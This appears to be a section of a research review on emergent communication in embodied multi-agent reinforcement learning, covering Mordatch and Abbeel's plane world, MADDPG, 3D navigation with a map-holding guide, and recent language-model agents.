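In a grid world, each move takes the listener to a neighbouring cell, and the observation usually lists what the cells contain. A robot can move any distance in any direction and has to work out what is around it from a camera image. *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) lets agents move freely on a plane but still gives them the position and colour of every landmark. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) keeps fixed steps and turns but has the listener find its way through 3D houses by sight.

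### Agents with goals for one another

On Mordatch and Abbeel's plane, each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a landmark, and the agent that should carry out the action. The red agent's goal might be for the blue agent to go to the green landmark, which the blue agent can learn only from the red one. All agents share one reward and use the same policy, and each can speak and listen at the same time. At each step, an agent can move, turn its gaze and send one of 20 symbols. It can also stay silent, which avoids the penalty for sending a symbol.

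Each agent sees the plane from its own position and rotated by its own random angle, so "top left" would mean different places to different agents. This rules out the kind of spatial code that developed in Kajić and colleagues' grid. The agents have to identify landmarks by colour instead.

### Training through the physics

Unlike in a grid world, the training program can calculate how a small change in a message would change an object's position on the plane, because position varies smoothly with force. An agent's velocity v and position p change at each step by

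v′ = 0.5v + 0.1(u + f)

p′ = p + 0.1v

where u is the force the agent chooses and f is any force from a collision. One extra unit of force adds 0.1 to the velocity. This moves the agent an extra 0.01 at the next step, 0.005 at the one after and so on, for a total of 0.02.

The program can therefore trace a message's effect through the listener's force and later positions to the reward, and pass the gradient back the same way. Mordatch and Abbeel smoothed out sudden collision forces and used the Gumbel-softmax method for the symbols. They chose this approach because policy-gradient estimates can be very noisy when agents send a series of messages, but it requires a complete, differentiable model of the world.

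The agents also earned a reward at the end of each episode for predicting one another's goals. Like the discriminator in gComm, this reward encourages informative messages whether or not any agent acts on them, so the code did not develop only from the reward for moving and looking.

### A reward for reusing symbols

A further reward encouraged the agents to use few symbols. Each time an agent sends symbol k, the reward changes by log p(k), where

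p(k) = nₖ / (α + n − 1)

Here nₖ is the number of times agents have sent that symbol, n is the total number of symbols sent, and α is a constant. If the denominator is 100, the penalty is 0.69 for a symbol sent 50 times and 3.00 for one sent five times. Common symbols have a lower penalty, so agents use them more, which lowers the penalty further.

This discourages synonyms and separate names for every combination. With three agents, three actions and three landmarks, naming every combination would take 27 symbols instead of nine.

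Mordatch and Abbeel first tried a smaller vocabulary, but training got stuck with different concepts sharing a symbol. With the penalty, agents could try many symbols early on and drop the unnecessary ones later. The researchers credit the compositional structure partly to this penalty and partly to training on many kinds of scene at once. They don't give a score for the codes' structure with and without it, so it is hard to tell how much the penalty contributed.

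### Words for actions, landmarks and agents

In tests, agents scored −0.392 with messages and −0.920 without them (closer to zero is better). Without messages, all the agents went to the centre of the landmarks. In training, the agents exchanged soft versions of the symbols and scored −0.332. Switching to discrete symbols reduced the benefit of communicating by only about 10%.

When there were two agents, they developed a symbol for each action and each landmark colour. The speaker usually sent "go to" before the colour. The listener then set off towards the centre of the landmarks and turned towards the right one when the colour arrived. This order helps because moving takes time. In a referential game, the listener chooses after receiving the whole message, so hearing one part early has no benefit.

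Groups of three agents developed separate symbols for the agents themselves, and the order of symbols varied. For example, one agent sent "go to, red, blue agent" and another sent "red agent, green, look at". When a scene had only one landmark or one possible action, the agents developed no symbol for it.

The agents also coped with some new situations. They ignored landmarks in unfamiliar colours. When two landmarks had the same colour, the speaker still named only the colour, and the listener went midway between them. Mordatch and Abbeel consider this a sensible response, but it also shows that the code was only as precise as the training scenes required.

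The researchers worked out the meanings by inspecting the messages. They did not measure how compositional the code was or hold back particular combinations of agent, action and landmark for testing. *Compositional properties of emergent languages in deep learning* makes the general criticism that researchers often claim to have found compositional languages without exact tests. But consistent meanings are fairly easy to spot with so few symbols.

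### Pointing, guiding and pushing

In these experiments the agents couldn't see one another. Mordatch and Abbeel then switched off the symbols and varied what the listener could observe.

| What the listener observes | How the speaker gets it to the landmark |
|---|---|
| The speaker's position and gaze | Looks at the landmark |
| The speaker's position only | Goes to the landmark, and the listener follows |
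| Neither the speaker nor any symbols | Pushes the listener there |

The speaker earned no direct reward for going to the landmark. The researchers give examples of these strategies but don't report how often each succeeded.

In a referential game the listener doesn't move, so the speaker can't guide or push it. If the listener could see the speaker's gaze, the speaker could use it to point, but that would only be another way to send a message. Guiding and pushing work when the reward depends on where the listener ends up, because the speaker can influence that with its own body. The speaker can push the listener to the right place even if the listener understands nothing. Success in such a task is therefore evidence of a message code only if the researcher rules out guiding and pushing.

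Chauhan and Bera had two robot arms move a bar. They hid from one arm the bar's position, velocity and tilt, and its partner's hand, because an arm that could observe the bar could tell where its partner was steering. They did not run the same task with this information visible, so the size of the effect of hiding it is unknown.

*Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020) describes a referential game in which the speaker communicates by moving its limbs in a simulated 3D world. Some movements take more energy than others, and both agents know this. Agents that have never trained together could use this shared knowledge to match movements with meanings, but they would have no such basis for interpreting arbitrary symbols. The listener only has to interpret the movements it sees and doesn't have to move itself.

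### Learning without a model of the physics

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler task on the same kind of plane. The speaker knows the colour of the target. The listener sees three coloured landmarks and has to go to the right one. The reward depends on the listener's distance from the target, so the agents get feedback before the listener arrives.

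Standard methods still failed. The listener reached the target 13.6% of the time with REINFORCE. With deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the best of the five methods, it succeeded 32.0% of the time, about as often as if it had picked a landmark at random. The DDPG speaker kept repeating one symbol, and the listener went to the middle of the landmarks.

Yet agents trained with traditional policy-gradient methods could learn if the listener only had to name the colour in a single step, or if the agents and landmarks always started in the same evenly spaced positions. Having to act over many steps made it much harder to develop a code, as in Bogin and colleagues' experiments. Lowe, Wu and colleagues suggest that the main problem is the inconsistent feedback a speaker gets when the listener responds wrongly to a good message.

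MADDPG gives each agent a critic that takes both agents' observations and actions as input during training, so the critic can learn when the speaker's symbol was right but the listener's movement was wrong. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, and the method didn't need a model of the physics.

The code can be as simple as in a referential game. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022) points out that the speaker only needs a consistent symbol for each colour, since the listener can see the landmarks. It also describes a harder version in which the listener has to avoid obstacles and can't see the landmarks. A colour name is then not enough, because the listener doesn't know where anything of that colour is.

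More recent results suggest that continuous movement is not itself a barrier to emergent communication. In Chauhan and Bera's driving task, where the vehicle could learn its destination only from messages, all seven training methods succeeded at least 93% of the time. Success depended on the length of training, though. The speaker used only one symbol for roughly the first 2 million steps, and a channel that appeared to be failing at 38% success reached 98% by 13 million steps.

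### A map and a camera

In Patel and colleagues' task, the navigator moves through a simulated house, looking for coloured cylinders in a given order. It sees a colour image with depth and knows which colour to find next. The guide has a map of the house showing all the cylinders and the navigator's position and direction. It doesn't know which colour comes next, so each agent has information the other needs.

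At every step, the agents exchange two rounds of messages. The navigator then moves forward 25 cm, turns 30 degrees or declares that it has found the object. A false declaration ends the episode. The agents receive a reward of 3 for each object found, a smaller reward for getting closer to it, and a penalty of 0.01 per step. They are trained with proximal policy optimization, so no gradients pass through the 3D environment.

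Patel and colleagues compared two kinds of message. An unstructured message is two real numbers. A structured message assigns probabilities to two "words", each represented by a list of numbers that the agents learn, and the receiver gets the average of these lists weighted by the probabilities. Neither kind is a discrete symbol. The researchers tried discrete symbols with the Gumbel-softmax method but couldn't train the agents successfully, perhaps because camera images are complex and the method can be numerically unstable.

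The agents trained with three objects per episode. The table shows how often they found all the objects in houses they had not trained in.

| Objects to find | No messages | Unstructured messages | Structured messages | One agent with map and camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 87% | 85% | 89% |
| 2 | 30% | 57% | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 10% | 53% | 58% | 61% |
| 4 | 7% | 23% | 32% | 27% |
| 5 | 2% | 7% | 14% | 8% |

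With three objects, structured messages closed 94% of the gap between no messages and the single agent, and unstructured messages closed 84%. The content of the messages mattered, since random messages were no better than none. Success with three objects was 12% with random unstructured messages and 9% with random structured ones.

Structured messages did better with two or more objects, and they led to shorter routes. The advantage can't come from a larger channel, because a structured message contains only one free number (its two probabilities must add up to 1), while an unstructured one contains two. The figures for four objects are less certain because the paper gives both 63% and 50% as the average share of objects found with structured messages, but both are higher than the 41% for unstructured ones.

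### Where the goal is, not which way to turn

The navigator's first message indicated the colour it was looking for. A simple classifier identified this colour from unstructured messages 69.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance among the eight colours. The structured messages divided the colours into two groups, with red, white and black in one and the remaining five in the other.

This grouping is often enough to identify the object the navigator wants when there are only two. If all pairs of different colours are equally likely, both objects belong to the same group in 13 of 28 cases (46%), and the guide can't tell from the message which one the navigator wants. The guide's reply was also less closely related to the current goal's position in these cases. A classifier could predict the reply from this position with 76% accuracy, compared with 84% when the colours belonged to different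 groups.

The guide's reply indicated where the goal was relative to the navigator. Patel and colleagues sorted the structured replies into three ranges, which roughly meant "behind you", "close in front" and "farther in front". With a single object in the house, they could predict the range from the goal's position 89% of the time. They found no strong sign that the messages also indicated the best next action.

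This differs from the BabyAI experiments, where messages sent at every step became commands. One possible reason is that the navigator sees much more than Unger and Bruni's listener did, including nearby walls, and can choose its own route. It is also hard for the guide to give exact directions, because each cell of its map is 80 cm wide, more than three times the length of a step.

The navigator stepped forward more often after the reply "farther in front" (63.4% of the time) than after "behind you" (43.9%). But these figures combine many situations, and the camera image also varies with the goal's location, so they don't isolate the effect of the message.

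A more direct test showed that the navigator relied on its camera once it could see the goal. Sending it random messages at that point did not change its overall performance. When the researchers placed a false goal in the house without adding it to the guide's map, the average share of objects found fell to 29%. Most of the guide's vocabulary describes goals in front of the navigator, but these messages can still help because a goal straight ahead may be hidden by a wall.

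The guide also had to know where the navigator was. When Patel and colleagues removed the navigator's position and direction from the map, the agents failed to learn the task. The researchers suspect that working out the position from what the navigator saw was too hard to learn at the same time as a code. In most grid experiments, the agents get such positions directly.

### Physical simulators since 2025

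A signal learned in a simple world may be less useful in a more realistic one. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation*, studied two wheeled robots that both had to reach food. Their controllers first evolved in a 2D grid, then continued evolving in a 3D simulator with friction, collisions and inertia.

In 3D, the signal made no clear difference to overall success. One robot reached the food 49.8% of the time with the signal and 49.0% without it. The other reached it 71.2% of the time with the signal and 73.4% without it. But stuck robots got free at 12.2% of decision points when they received a signal, compared with 1.5% when they didn't. The signal seems to have helped robots get free rather than guiding them to the food. The comparison of stuck robots is only suggestive, because a robot receives a signal only after its partner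 has reached the food, and its situation may differ in other ways by then.

Montes-Gonzalez also fixed the form of the signal in advance, as a number that depends on the partner's direction and distance. The robots could evolve a response to it but couldn't develop new symbols. The experiment therefore tests whether a use of signals still works in a different world, not whether a code can develop in 3D.

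### Agents that already know a language

Agents built on language models start from a human language, so most research on them addresses a different problem. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of communication between language models through their internal states, distinguishes this problem from emergent communication, in which fairly small networks usually learn their messages and behaviour together. Language models already have rich representations, and the problem is how to share these without damaging the models' existing abilities.

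In *Token Communication-Assisted Collaborative Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two such agents search for objects and carry them to a goal. Both use the language model Gemma 4 and can see, navigate and handle objects. They begin with messages in ordinary language and condense them into short sequences of tokens suited to the task. The listener has to act, but the tokens get their meanings from sentences the model already understands. The system can therefore show how far agents can compress a language for carrying objects, but not how they could develop one from reward.

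In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), a robot again learns to use an existing language, here to navigate with information from people. A policy trained on language produced by a language model performed about as well with people's informal instructions as a policy that received perfect structured data.

The reasons for this shift are partly practical. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that even when researchers teach agents to associate observations with descriptions in human language, the codes that emerge may carry useless information, work only in the setting where they developed, and be hard to interpret. For example, it took trained classifiers to work out what Patel and colleagues' agents meant by two numbers.

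*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* tests whether two language models can develop a new protocol while their weights stay fixed, and describes such research as only beginning. The models play a referential game, so neither has to move.
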